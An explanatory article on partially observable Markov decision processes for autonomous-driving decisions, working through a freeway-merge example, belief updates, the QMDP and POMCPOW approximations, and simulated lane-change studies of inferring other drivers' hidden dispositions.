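# Partially observable decision models for autonomous driving, and the route planning they leave out

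## How driving becomes a decision problem with hidden information

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions made without seeing everything that affects the outcome. Researchers in autonomous driving use it because a car's sensors can measure where other road users are and how fast they are moving, but not what they are about to do. A planner built on the model assigns a probability to each action another driver might take next, updates those probabilities as the driver moves, and evaluates each manoeuvre against all of these possible actions. The mathematics comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied it to problems in artificial intelligence, using the example of a robot finding its way around an office building where many corridors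 look alike.

Most work on driving concerns choices that play out over a few seconds, such as whether to change lanes or whether to go first at a junction. A separate program usually chooses the roads and passes the route to the program that picks manoeuvres.

### One trip, three levels of decision

Suppose a robotaxi takes a passenger from a suburb to the airport at eight in the morning. When to leave and whether to take the freeway or go through town are strategic decisions, made before the trip starts. On the freeway ramp, the car has to find a gap in the traffic, and later it has to move over for its exit and let a pedestrian cross in front of the terminal. These decisions are made over seconds and are called tactical. The constant small corrections to steering, throttle and brake are operational.

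The three names go back to a 1985 paper by the psychologist J. A. Michon. The engineering society SAE International builds on them in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard's central term, the dynamic driving task, covers "all of the real-time operational and tactical functions" needed to operate a vehicle in traffic. It excludes strategic functions such as trip scheduling and choosing destinations and waypoints. The standard lists six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to events there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn or signals. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy of automated mobility, presents the same definition as the current consensus.

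SAE International makes this exclusion because it treats whether, when and where to go, and by what route, as the user's decisions, even if navigation software does some of the work. It acknowledges that in a ride-hailing or delivery fleet, software may also set the timing, route and even destination, for purposes defined by the fleet's dispatcher. J3016 only defines terms and places no requirements on design, so an engineer could build a single planner for both lanes and roads without contradicting it.

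In practice, designers have mostly kept the levels apart. In *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues (2019) describe the usual chain of three programs. A mission planner picks the sequence of roads, a behaviour planner picks manoeuvres that follow those roads, and a local planner turns each manoeuvre into a smooth path that the vehicle can drive. If a road turns out to be closed, the mission planner has to plan again, as satellite navigation does. Ilievski and colleagues then set mission planning aside because they consider it sufficiently discussed elsewhere. POMDPs in driving mostly do the behaviour planner's job, so they take the route as given, which is a problem when the lane that moves fastest now is the wrong one for the exit ahead.

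### The parts of the model

In the freeway ramp example, the automated car, which the literature calls the ego vehicle, is nearing the end of the ramp beside a car in the nearest freeway lane. The other driver may or may not intend to open a gap. The ego vehicle can merge now, give way and fall in behind, or hold its speed briefly to see whether the other car slows.

Some invented numbers make the case small enough to solve by hand. The other driver yields with probability 0.5. During any one look, a driver who is going to yield slows with probability 0.8, and a driver who is not going to yield slows for an unrelated reason with probability 0.2. The reward is +10 for merging in front of a driver who is going to yield, 0 for giving way, and −100 for merging in front of a driver who is not going to yield, because somebody then has to brake hard. Each look subtracts 0.2 from the reward for lost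 time, and the ramp is long enough for two looks.

*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) represents a POMDP as a list of seven items, (S, A, T, R, O, Z, γ), each with a plain meaning in driving.

| Symbol | Name | In driving generally | On the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | States | Position and speed of every vehicle, plus whatever the sensors cannot measure | The other driver will yield, or will not |
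| A | Actions | Accelerations, lane changes or whole manoeuvres | Merge, give way, look |
| T | Transition model | How likely each next state is, given the present state and the action | The driver's intention stays the same during the looks |
| R | Reward | Credit for progress, penalties for danger or discomfort | +10, −100, 0, and −0.2 for each look |
| O | Observations | What the sensors can report | The other car slows, or does not |
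| Z | Observation model | How likely each report is in each state | 0.8 from a yielder, 0.2 from anyone else |
| γ | Discount factor | How much a reward counts if it comes later, from 0 to 1 | 1, since everything happens within seconds |

Without O and Z, the list describes an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the planner always knows the present state and is unsure only about what its actions will lead to. In both models, "Markov" means that the next state can depend only on the present state and the action. The designer therefore has to include in the state any information from the past that affects what happens next. For example, if it matters that the driver behind has been tailgating for the last minute, the state must include something that reflects this, such as a number for how aggressive that driver is.

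Designers express their priorities through the reward. Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that no planner can rule out every collision, since another vehicle can always force one, so engineers can only make danger unlikely and must decide how much time to give up for that. They write the objective as efficiency plus a weight times safety, and note that the weight is often difficult to choose in advance.

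### What can be hidden

A driver's intention is what they are about to do or where they are heading, such as yielding, turning left or taking the exit. It can change within seconds, sometimes in response to the ego vehicle. A driver's disposition, such as timid or aggressive, lasts longer and affects how to interpret everything else they do. A timid driver may slow whenever a car appears on a ramp, without intending to let it in, so slowing is weaker evidence of yielding from a timid driver than from a bold one. A model can include both intention and disposition. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) describes one in which a pedestrian is either reckless or cautious and, separately, either does or does not intend to cross the street.

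A truck or a building may conceal a car altogether, so the car's presence can be hidden regardless of what anyone is thinking. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car approaching an intersection that has to work out from sound whether an ambulance is near, and from camera images what colour the traffic light is. Both facts are definite, but the car has imperfect access to them.

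These differences show up in the transition model. A designer normally holds a disposition fixed throughout an encounter, lets an intention switch with some probability, and keeps a concealed car moving along its road.

Observation can reduce all of this uncertainty, at least in principle, but not the uncertainty from gusts of wind or small irregularities in how a driver presses a pedal. Sunberg and Kochenderfer use the statistical terms epistemic for uncertainty that learning can reduce and aleatory for uncertainty that it cannot. They accept that much of the uncertainty on the road is aleatory for practical purposes, but classify uncertainty about other drivers' internal states as epistemic. The classification affects planning because a planner that models another driver's yielding as an independent coin toss at every instant can learn nothing from watching that driver, and therefore has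 no reason to do so.

### Belief, value and policy

The planner's belief is the list of probabilities it gives to the possible states. On the ramp this comes down to one number, the probability that the other driver yields, which starts at 0.5. After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = Z(o | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

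The sum in the middle predicts the probability of s′ from every state s the world might have been in and how likely each was to lead to s′. The factor in front corrects that prediction by how likely the sensor report would be in s′. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of that report, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues say that a belief calculated in this way is a complete summary of the past. Someone who knows the current belief would learn nothing more about the current state from a record of every earlier action and observation. They also explain why a single best estimate with a margin of error is inadequate. Their robot may be nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner of a building, on either the fourth floor or the seventh, and averaging the two puts it on a floor where it almost certainly is not. Similarly, if a car averages the possibilities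 that another driver will yield and will not, it plans for a driver who half-yields and is unprepared for either real possibility.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief. Its value is the total reward to expect from following it, with later rewards discounted by γ. The best achievable value, V(b), obeys a recursion:

V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

The value of each action is its expected immediate reward plus the value of the belief that each possible observation would lead to, weighted by how likely that observation is. The best action is the one with the largest total. The formula does not distinguish actions that move the car forward from actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this an important feature of the approach, because nearly every action does some of both. Lauri and colleagues give the example of a car that slows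 as it approaches a junction without signals. It loses a little time but learns what others intend, and may get through sooner as a result.

The belief also changes how prediction fits into the car's software. Many systems use a separate module to forecast where other road users will go, then pass the forecast to the planner. In a POMDP, the planner makes the forecast itself and can account for how the ego vehicle's own moves affect it. Ilievski and colleagues think this may give safer trajectories, especially where people change their minds in response to the car.

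### Solving the merge by hand

Merging at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so the ego vehicle should not do it. For a belief p that the driver yields, the expected value is 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91.

Starting from even odds, two observed slowings raise the belief enough to make merging worthwhile. A yielder is four times as likely to slow as a non-yielder, so each slowing multiplies the odds by four. The odds become 4 to 1 after one slowing, a belief of 0.8, and 16 to 1 after two, a belief of 0.94. Merging loses 12 on average at 0.8 and gains about 3.5 at 0.94. A look that shows no slowing divides the odds by four, which lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.2.

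The ego vehicle therefore looks once and gives way if the other car does not slow, since slowing on a second look would only bring the belief back to 0.5. If the other car does slow, the ego vehicle looks again and merges only if the other car slows again. The probability that the other car is a yielder and slows twice is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability that it is a non-yielder and slows twice is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. Merging therefore contributes 0.32 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 1.2 to the plan's expected value. The first look always subtracts 0.2, and the second happens half the time, so it subtracts 0.1 on average. This leaves an expected value of 0.9, and no other plan does better.

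Repeating the calculation for other starting beliefs gives the whole policy. With two looks available, the ego vehicle should give way if its belief is below about 0.41, look if it is between 0.41 and 0.99, and merge immediately only if it is above 0.99. The merging threshold is higher than 0.91 because the penalty for looking is so small here. At a belief of 0.95, merging immediately is already worthwhile, but looking first has a higher expected value.

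Two simpler planners do worse on this ramp. The first treats yielding as pure chance, so it calculates an expected value of −45 for merging at every moment and always gives way, for a value of 0. The second treats the most likely intention as certain, so it merges after the other car first slows, when the belief that the driver will yield is 0.8, for an average loss of 12 per merge. Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared a POMDP planner with roughly these two kinds of planner, one over-cautious and one over-confident, on a simulated freeway.

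The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the penalty for merging in front of a non-yielder were −1000, the belief would have to pass 0.99, which takes four slowings in a row, so a car with time for only two observations should give way. An error in the observation model is worse because nothing signals it. Suppose non-yielders slow 40 percent of the time but the designer assumed 20 percent. The belief still climbs to 0.94 after two slowings and the ego vehicle still merges, but the plan's average return is about −5.1 instead of the expected 0.9.

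The Tiger problem is a textbook case that Lauri and colleagues use throughout their survey. A person faces two doors, with a treasure behind one (+10) and a tiger behind the other (−100). The person can also listen for the tiger, which has a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 percent of the time.

### Why real traffic needs approximation

The ramp example has two hidden states, two observations and two looks. According to Lauri and colleagues, exact methods suit problems with up to a few dozen states, but ten drivers who each might or might not yield have 1,024 combinations of intentions, even without counting their positions and speeds.

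Faster computers will not remove the obstacle. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. PSPACE contains all the NP-complete problems, and computer scientists suspect that it contains harder ones too. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis note that polynomial time is enough when the planner can see the state. They also showed that, even with unlimited computation in advance, a machine most likely could not carry out an optimal policy efficiently while running, so a manufacturer probably cannot do all the hard computation at the factory and load the result into the car. Kochenderfer, Wheeler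 and Wray (2022), in *Offline Belief State Planning*, a chapter of their textbook on decision making, add that the general problem is not computable when there is no limit on the number of steps.

These results apply only to exact solutions in the worst case. They don't rule out good approximate solutions for the situations that occur in real traffic, and the usual way to find those is belief-tree search. The root of the tree is the current belief. It has a branch for each action, and each of these splits into a branch for each observation that might follow. Each observation leads to a new belief, from which the pattern repeats. The hand calculation for the ramp searched a very small tree of this kind. The full tree for t steps has (number of actions × number of observations)^t end points, which is about 66 million for nine manoeuvres, ten distinguishable observations and four steps.

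Current methods therefore use simulation to grow only part of the tree. In a run for the ramp example, the program draws a state from the belief, such as "will not yield". It picks an action, such as looking, and draws an observation from the model, such as no slowing. It then picks another action, perhaps giving way, and uses the total reward of −0.2 to update the running averages of the actions it tried. The next run starts with a fresh draw. Lauri and colleagues describe two well-known versions. POMCP spends most of its runs on actions with good averages so far, but still tries the others now and then. DESPOT fixes a limited number of random scenarios at the start and searches only the branches that occur in them. With a hundred scenarios, the tree shrinks from 66 million end points to at most about 656,000. After the car carries out the best first action and receives a real observation,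 the program updates the belief and searches again.

Both methods have drawbacks. POMCP can spend a long time searching a deep branch that looked promising but turns out to be poor. It is guaranteed to find the best action only as the number of runs grows without limit, and a driving program has to choose in a fraction of a second. Any method that samples can also miss rare disasters. The best plan on the ramp ends in a merge in front of a non-yielder in 2 percent of cases. There is a 36 percent chance that fifty simulated runs of that plan include no such merge, in which case the plan looks worth about 3 instead of 0.9.

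The number of road users also limits this approach. Ilievski and colleagues judged in 2019 that planning over beliefs about everyone's intentions was computationally intractable in busy scenes.

### QMDP, and what it gets wrong

An older shortcut avoids most of the tree. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced QMDP, which plans as if everything hidden will become known after the next step. The method first solves the easy version of the problem, the MDP in which the planner sees the true state. This gives a number Q(s, a) for each state and action: the value of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly, with full knowledge, from then on. QMDP then averages these numbers over the belief and picks the action with the highest average:

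QMDP value of action a = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

On the ramp, merging scores −45 and giving way scores 0, as before. The methods differ in how they value looking. QMDP assumes that one look reveals whether the other driver will yield, so the planner can then merge in front of a yielding driver for +10 or give way to any other for 0. It therefore values the first look at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 = 4.8. The correct value is 0.9, because seeing the driver slow once still leaves a one-in-five chance that the driver will not yield.

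QMDP always errs in this direction when its calculation runs to completion. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that its value is an upper bound on the true one, since no planner can do better than one with full knowledge from the next step onward. Its choices can still be good. If each look subtracts 0.2 from the reward, a QMDP planner on the ramp correctly looks first, looks again if the other car slows, and merges after seeing it slow twice. Its only mistake comes when the other car doesn't slow. The belief is then 0.2, QMDP values another look at 1.8, and the car takes a second look that cannot change its decision. It ends up with 0.8 instead of 0.9.

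Now suppose each look carries a penalty of 2, because the ramp is short or there is a queue behind. The correct choice is to give way at once, since the best plan that starts with a look would gain the same 1.2 from merging but lose 3 from looking, a net loss of 1.8. QMDP values the first look at 5 − 2 = 3, so a car using it looks anyway. Looking stops being worthwhile at a penalty of 0.8, but QMDP keeps choosing it until the penalty reaches 5.

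A less obvious fault of QMDP is that it ignores how informative a look is, because its formula omits the observation model Z. Suppose the ego vehicle could also edge towards the lane line while it watches, for a reward of −0.3, and that this made the other driver's response much more informative, with yielders slowing 95 percent of the time and non-yielders 5 percent. The same plan of two looks would be worth about 3.9 with edging looks. QMDP assigns a value of 4.7 to the edging look and 4.8 to the plain one, so it selects the plain one.

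Kochenderfer and colleagues note that QMDP can misjudge the value of some actions, such as glancing over the shoulder before a lane change. They add that the method can do well where the best policy doesn't give up reward to gather information. Much of driving fits that description, since a car following its lane gets fresh observations many times a second without doing anything extra. That helps explain why this shortcut is still used. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) applies QMDP to driving among road users with hidden intentions, because the method lets a computer do much of the work in parallel.

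Other research addresses the information gathering that QMDP leaves out. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) addresses how a car can recognise that its predictions of a person's behaviour are ambiguous, and then move in a way that reveals the person's intention. Edging out from the ramp is one such move. The other driver may also respond to the edging by deciding to yield or to close the gap. To rely on this response, a planner would need a transition model in which the ego vehicle's actions change the other driver's intention as well as reveal it.

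## Three lane changes on a crowded freeway

By 2020 several groups had shown POMDP planners driving sensibly in simulation, but few had measured how much they improved on simpler planners. Sunberg and Kochenderfer tried to do so in a freeway study published that year and revised in 2022. They hypothesized that a planner can improve safety and efficiency at once by inferring how timid or aggressive each nearby driver is. They gave every planner the same basic search method and varied only what it assumed about other drivers, so any difference in the results should come from those assumptions.

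### The task and the reward

The ego vehicle starts in the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway and has to reach the leftmost lane within 1,000 m. This limit represents a route with an exit or a fork ahead. The vehicle makes a decision every 0.75 s, and each lane change takes two decision steps, so the three lane changes need at least 4.5 s. At 33 m/s (120 km/h), it covers the 1,000 m in about 30 s. The simulation includes up to ten vehicles and covers the road from 50 m behind the ego vehicle to 50 m ahead. New vehicles enter at the back if they are faster than the ego vehicle and at the front if they are slower.

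The state contains the position and velocity of every vehicle, plus eight numbers describing each human driver's disposition. The ego vehicle measures positions and velocities exactly but never observes the eight numbers. An earlier version of the problem, in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017), had up to 40 visible quantities and 72 hidden ones.

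Nine of the ten actions combine a choice of speed (slow down, hold, speed up) with a choice of lane (left, stay, right). The tenth is braking hard enough that the ego vehicle can stop even if the car in front suddenly brakes at the physical limit of 8 m/s². Before each decision the program deletes any action that could end in a crash.

The reward for each step is:

R = goal − λ × (hard brake + too slow)

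Each term in words is 1 if the event happens during the step and 0 otherwise. "Goal" means reaching the left lane within the limit. "Hard brake" means any vehicle slows by more than 4 m/s², and "too slow" means any vehicle falls below 15 m/s (54 km/h). The ego vehicle therefore loses reward when it forces another vehicle to brake hard. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for danger. At λ = 0.5, a hard brake cancels half the reward for reaching the lane. At λ = 8, the penalty is eight times that reward, so the planner should abandon the lane change if the chance of making someone brake hard is more than about one in eight.

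### How the simulated drivers behave

Two formulas from traffic research control the human drivers. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets their acceleration. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), used it to reproduce traffic jams recorded on German freeways. For a driver at speed v with a gap g to the car in front, it gives:

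acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g\*/g)²]

g\* = g₀ + Tv + vΔv ÷ (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, a is their maximum acceleration, b is the deceleration they find comfortable and g\* is the gap they want. That gap consists of a minimum distance g₀ for standing traffic, the distance covered in a preferred time gap T, and an extra amount that depends on Δv, the speed at which they are approaching the car ahead. On an empty road, the final term of the first formula vanishes and the driver accelerates until v reaches v₀. In traffic, the same term makes them brake when the real gap is too small.

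Treiber and colleagues explain why drivers in this model don't crash. Suppose a driver approaching a stationary obstacle needs to brake at a steady 4 m/s² to stop in time, but finds 2 m/s² comfortable. The model brakes at 4² ÷ 2 = 8 m/s², which quickly reduces the deceleration needed. If the driver needed only 1 m/s², the model would brake at 0.5 m/s² at first and harder later.

The other formula decides when drivers change lanes. Its name is MOBIL, for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". A driver first checks that the car that would be behind them in the new lane would not have to brake harder than a limit, b_safe. The driver then moves over if:

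own gain in acceleration + p × (gain of the new follower + gain of the old follower) > threshold

The politeness factor p ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a lane change would increase a driver's acceleration by 0.5 m/s², reduce the new follower's by 0.8 and increase the old follower's by 0.1. A driver with p = 0 counts only the 0.5 and changes lanes. A driver with p = 1 also counts both followers' changes in full, which brings the total to −0.2, and so stays in the current lane.

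The timid, normal and aggressive drivers come from Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*. Sunberg and Kochenderfer changed a few values so that the normal driver lies exactly halfway between the other two. For example, they raised the timid driver's time gap from 1.8 s to 2.0 s.

| Trait | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
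| Desired time gap T (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap in standing traffic g₀ (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable deceleration b (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Politeness p | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Limit on the new follower's braking b_safe (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Lane-change threshold (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Following distance reveals whether a driver is timid or aggressive. At 30 m/s behind a car at the same speed, Δv is zero, so a timid driver wants a gap of 4 + 2 × 30 = 64 m and an aggressive one wants 30 m. Kesting and colleagues show that drivers settle further back than g\* as they approach their desired speed, so the gaps they actually keep can differ by more. In steady traffic at 25 m/s, their formula gives a gap of about 92 m for the timid driver and about 27 m for the aggressive one.

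These traits also determine which lane changes are safe. Suppose the ego vehicle could move into a lane 27 m ahead of another car, with both travelling at 30 m/s. According to the IDM, an aggressive driver in that car would brake at 1.2 m/s², a normal driver at 3.8 and a timid driver at 4.8. Only the timid driver brakes hard enough to count as a safety violation. In this model, aggressive drivers are the safest to cut in front of because they accept shorter gaps.

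### Estimating a disposition with a particle filter

The planner has to maintain a belief about eight continuous traits for every driver, and a finite list of probabilities can't cover all their possible values. Sunberg and Kochenderfer approximate the belief with a particle filter, which keeps 5,000 guesses, or particles, for each car. Each particle is one complete set of eight traits.

At every step, the filter uses the driver models to predict where each particle's version of the driver would be 0.75 s later, then compares the predictions with the car's real movement. A particle that predicted the speed exactly gets a weight of 1, and the weight falls linearly to 0 as the error grows. For a driver with a maximum acceleration of 1.4 m/s², an error of 0.35 m/s gives a weight of 0.5, and an error of 0.7 m/s or more gives 0. A particle that also predicted the wrong lane keeps a twentieth of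 its weight. The filter then draws a new set of 5,000 particles from the old one, choosing heavier particles more often, so the new set concentrates around traits that explain what the driver has done.

At 30 m/s and 40 m behind a car going the same speed, a timid driver would slow by about 1.7 m/s in one step, while an aggressive driver would speed up by about 0.1 m/s. The simulation adds some random variation to each driver's acceleration, but so little that one step is enough to tell these two apart. Drivers with less extreme traits take longer to identify.

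Some traits hardly show in a driver's behavior. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017), an earlier version of the study, notes that the simulated drivers spend most of their time close to their desired speed. This makes the desired speed easy to estimate. But a driver cruising at that speed on an open road has an acceleration of about zero whatever their time gap or comfortable deceleration, and those traits determine how they will react when the ego vehicle moves in front of them.

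### Five planners and an upper bound

Two of the planners learn nothing about individual drivers. One assumes that every driver is normal. In the example with the 27 m gap, it predicts a deceleration of 3.8 m/s², just inside the limit, and goes ahead even if the driver is timid. The other, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the naive MDP, treats all the uncertainty as chance. It accounts for the range of dispositions in the population, but plans as though every driver drew a new one at random every 0.75 s.

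The remaining three planners use the particle filter but differ in what they do with its output. The mean-state planner averages the particles and treats the average as certain. If half the particles are timid and half are aggressive, the average is a normal driver, and the planner makes the same mistake in the 27 m gap as the one that assumes everyone is normal. QMDP, the shortcut that assumes full knowledge after the next step, does better here because it evaluates the timid and aggressive versions separately and calculates a 50 percent chance of a hard brake.

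The fifth planner, POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening), continues to represent uncertainty deeper in the search tree. This is difficult when observations are continuous. If a simulated car ends a step at 29.83 m/s, no later simulation will produce exactly the same speed, so every run starts a new branch and the tree never grows past its first layer. Capping the number of branches, and raising the cap slowly as runs accumulate, partly solves this problem. With the freeway study's settings, an action tried 1,000 times has about nine observation branches.

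The cap creates another problem, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer identified in their 2017 paper on solvers. Each branch still contains only the one simulated state that created it, so once a simulation enters the branch, the program plans as if every driver's traits were known exactly. They proved that a slightly modified version of the capped search converges to the QMDP answer, so running it longer doesn't fix the problem. POMCPOW corrects this by letting many simulated states share a branch. It weights each state by how likely that state was to produce the branch's observation, then draws a state from the weighted collection before simulating further. Each branch in effect contains its own small particle filter. After a branch in which the car behind slows sharply, most of the weight is on states with a timid driver, but some remains on others.

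For comparison, an all-knowing planner receives every driver's true traits. No real car could have this information, but the planner's results give an approximate upper limit on what better estimation could achieve.

### What the trade-off curves show

Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran each planner at five values of λ from 0.5 to 8, with 5,000 simulations at each, because a comparison at a single value would depend on how much that value favours caution. For each value, they plotted the share of runs in which the car reached the left lane against the share that stayed free of unsafe events. The curve joining a planner's five points shows its trade-offs between success and safety. A planner whose curve shows more safety at every level of success is better, regardless of how much weight hard braking is given.

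POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations compared with the two planners that learn nothing, or raised the success rate by 50 percent. The planner that assumed all drivers were normal often reached the left lane but caused many violations. The naive MDP could be very safe, but it reached the lane in at most 80 percent of runs at any setting. The mean-state planner usually beat both, although it still took too many risks. QMDP did better than the mean-state planner, and POMCPOW matched or exceeded QMDP.

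The curves also had kinks where a planner became less safe as the penalty for danger went up. Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute this to the car waiting longer for a good gap when the penalty is heavier, which leaves more time for somebody to brake hard. In the two worst cases, the number of hard brakes per kilometre did fall as λ rose, which supports this explanation. Making a planner more hesitant isn't enough to make it safe if its model of other drivers is poor.

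POMCPOW's lead over QMDP was small in much of the study because the ego vehicle learns about other drivers by travelling among them. The 2017 solver paper includes a similar lane-change test that gave each method one second of computation per decision. DESPOT, which searches a fixed set of random scenarios, had the best average score at 36.0. POMCPOW scored 30.9, and the capped search that behaves like QMDP scored 29.6. In another test from the same paper, where the planner had to make a detour to find out where it was, POMCPOW scored 56.1 and QMDP scored −6.4. On the freeway, searching further ahead helped more than treating future beliefs carefully. That one-second limit is longer than the 0.75 s between decisions in the freeway study, but newer solvers such as *Vec-QMDP* aim for real-time use.

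### When traits go together

The results depended strongly on whether a driver's traits were correlated. Sunberg and Kochenderfer set the correlation, ρ, to 0, 0.75 or 1, but each trait on its own was always spread evenly across its range.

When ρ is 1, a single number for aggressiveness fixes all eight traits. A driver who prefers 36.1 m/s is halfway between normal and aggressive on that trait, so their time gap must be 1.25 s and their politeness 0.25. Desired speed is easy to observe, so the filter can soon infer all eight traits. With little uncertainty left, the mean-state planner, QMDP and POMCPOW all came close to the all-knowing planner. When ρ is 0, a driver's speed can't be used to predict how they will respond to a car that pulls in front of them. In this case QMDP clearly beat the mean-state planner and POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP, but all three remained well short of the upper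 bound.

The 2017 version reported a similar pattern in a slightly different task. The task had no distance limit and rewarded the ego vehicle for every step spent in the left lane, so efficiency was measured by the time needed to get there. With uncorrelated traits and an average of 0.5 hard brakes per run, the all-knowing planner arrived 9.0 s sooner than the planner that assumed everyone was normal, which cut the time by about half. When both planners took 10 s on average, the all-knowing planner's runs had 0.40 fewer hard brakes each, also a reduction of about half. The POMDP planner closed roughly half of this gap when the traits were uncorrelated and all of it when they were fully correlated. It used the capped search, so its plans were probably close to those of QMDP.

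Sunberg and colleagues concluded in 2017 that advanced planning offers a large benefit when drivers' hidden traits are correlated with visible ones. In 2020, Sunberg and Kochenderfer concluded that simple methods are adequate in that case. The two conclusions are compatible because they use different comparisons. Correlation increases the benefit of estimating drivers' dispositions, but once a planner has the estimates, correlation reduces the benefit of accounting for their remaining error. Which effect matters more on real roads depends on how traits are distributed among drivers, which neither study measured. Sunberg and colleagues called full correlation "rather unrealistic" in the 2017 paper.

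### Planning with the wrong drivers

In the main experiment, the planner was given the true range of every trait in the population. Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested planners that had wrong information about the traits. Errors about the correlation between traits did little harm. QMDP and POMCPOW planners that assumed either no correlation or full correlation lost performance only gradually as the true correlation moved away from their assumption.

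Errors about the range of traits were more serious, but only when the real range was wider than the assumed one. The planner always assumed the ranges in the table, while the simulation stretched or shrank the real ones around the normal driver by a factor between 0.2 and 2. At a factor of 2, real time gaps ran from 0.5 s to 2.5 s, while the planner assumed 1 s to 2 s. Performance dropped considerably with wider ranges, both in absolute terms and relative to the all-knowing planner, but almost not at all with narrower ones.

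Bayes' rule accounts for most of this asymmetry. Observations can remove possibilities from the initial belief but cannot add new ones. If the initial belief is too wide, some particles represent drivers who do not exist, and the filter discards those particles after a few steps because their predictions are wrong. If it is too narrow, a driver with a time gap of 2.5 s has no matching particle. At 30 m/s that driver wants 75 m for the time gap alone, while the most timid particles assume 60 m. The filter settles on the nearest particles, and the planner then underestimates how hard the driver will brake. Sunberg and Kochenderfer recommend starting with a range wider than the designer expects to need.

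### Joining the freeway

Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, applied the same ideas to a car entering the freeway from a ramp. They reduced the hidden disposition to one number, a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. The driver model, from *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019), extends the IDM with a rule that the freeway driver makes room if the merging car's time to the merge point is less than c times their own. If the merging car is 3 s away and the freeway driver is 5 s away, the driver makes room only if c is above 0.6. Drivers with c between 0.6 and 1 would behave identically in this case, so the filter cannot find the exact value, and the planner doesn't need it.

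Kruse and colleagues used a particle filter to estimate c and POMCPOW to choose the merging car's acceleration. They ran 500 trials for each strategy, half with a fully cooperative driver and half with one who ignored the merging car. They set the starting speeds so that the two cars would conflict.

| Strategy of the merging car | Hard braking, cooperative driver | Hard braking, uncooperative driver |
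|---|---|---|
| Estimate c while driving | 0% | 0% |
| Assume no cooperation | 0% | 0% |
| Assume full cooperation | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| Follow a noisy IDM, ignoring c | 4.0% | 100% |

The results are strong evidence against assuming that others will cooperate, but weaker evidence for estimating cooperation, since a planner that always assumed none did equally well on this measure. That planner also merged quickly in this set-up, because it sped up to get in ahead of the other car. On the four-lane freeway, by contrast, caution prevented at least a fifth of the naive MDP's lane changes. The ramp trials also included only the two extremes of cooperation, which are the easiest cases for a filter to tell apart.

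### How far the results reach

Neither study measured crashes. Sunberg and Kochenderfer could not find a suitable model of how people behave in the moments before a collision, so they used drivers who never crash and removed every ego action that could lead to one. They argue that a real car would have a separate low-level system to prevent crashes anyway. Hard braking and very low speed are proxies for danger, and hard braking is also a proxy for discomfort. A planner that halves the number of hard brakes may reduce real accidents by more than half or by less, and the simulation cannot show which.

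A larger problem is that the planner and the simulated traffic use the same formulas. Even in the tests with wrong models, the simulated drivers followed the IDM and MOBIL, only with numbers that differed from the planner's assumptions. No setting of the eight traits describes a real driver who is looking at a phone or who closes a gap out of annoyance. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the driver models the main weakness of their work, because traffic researchers developed them to reproduce the flow of thousands of cars, not the reactions of one. Better data on lane changes would be hard to get. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) reports that lane changes in a set of highway recordings were too rare to fit MOBIL reliably, and uses standard values from the literature instead.

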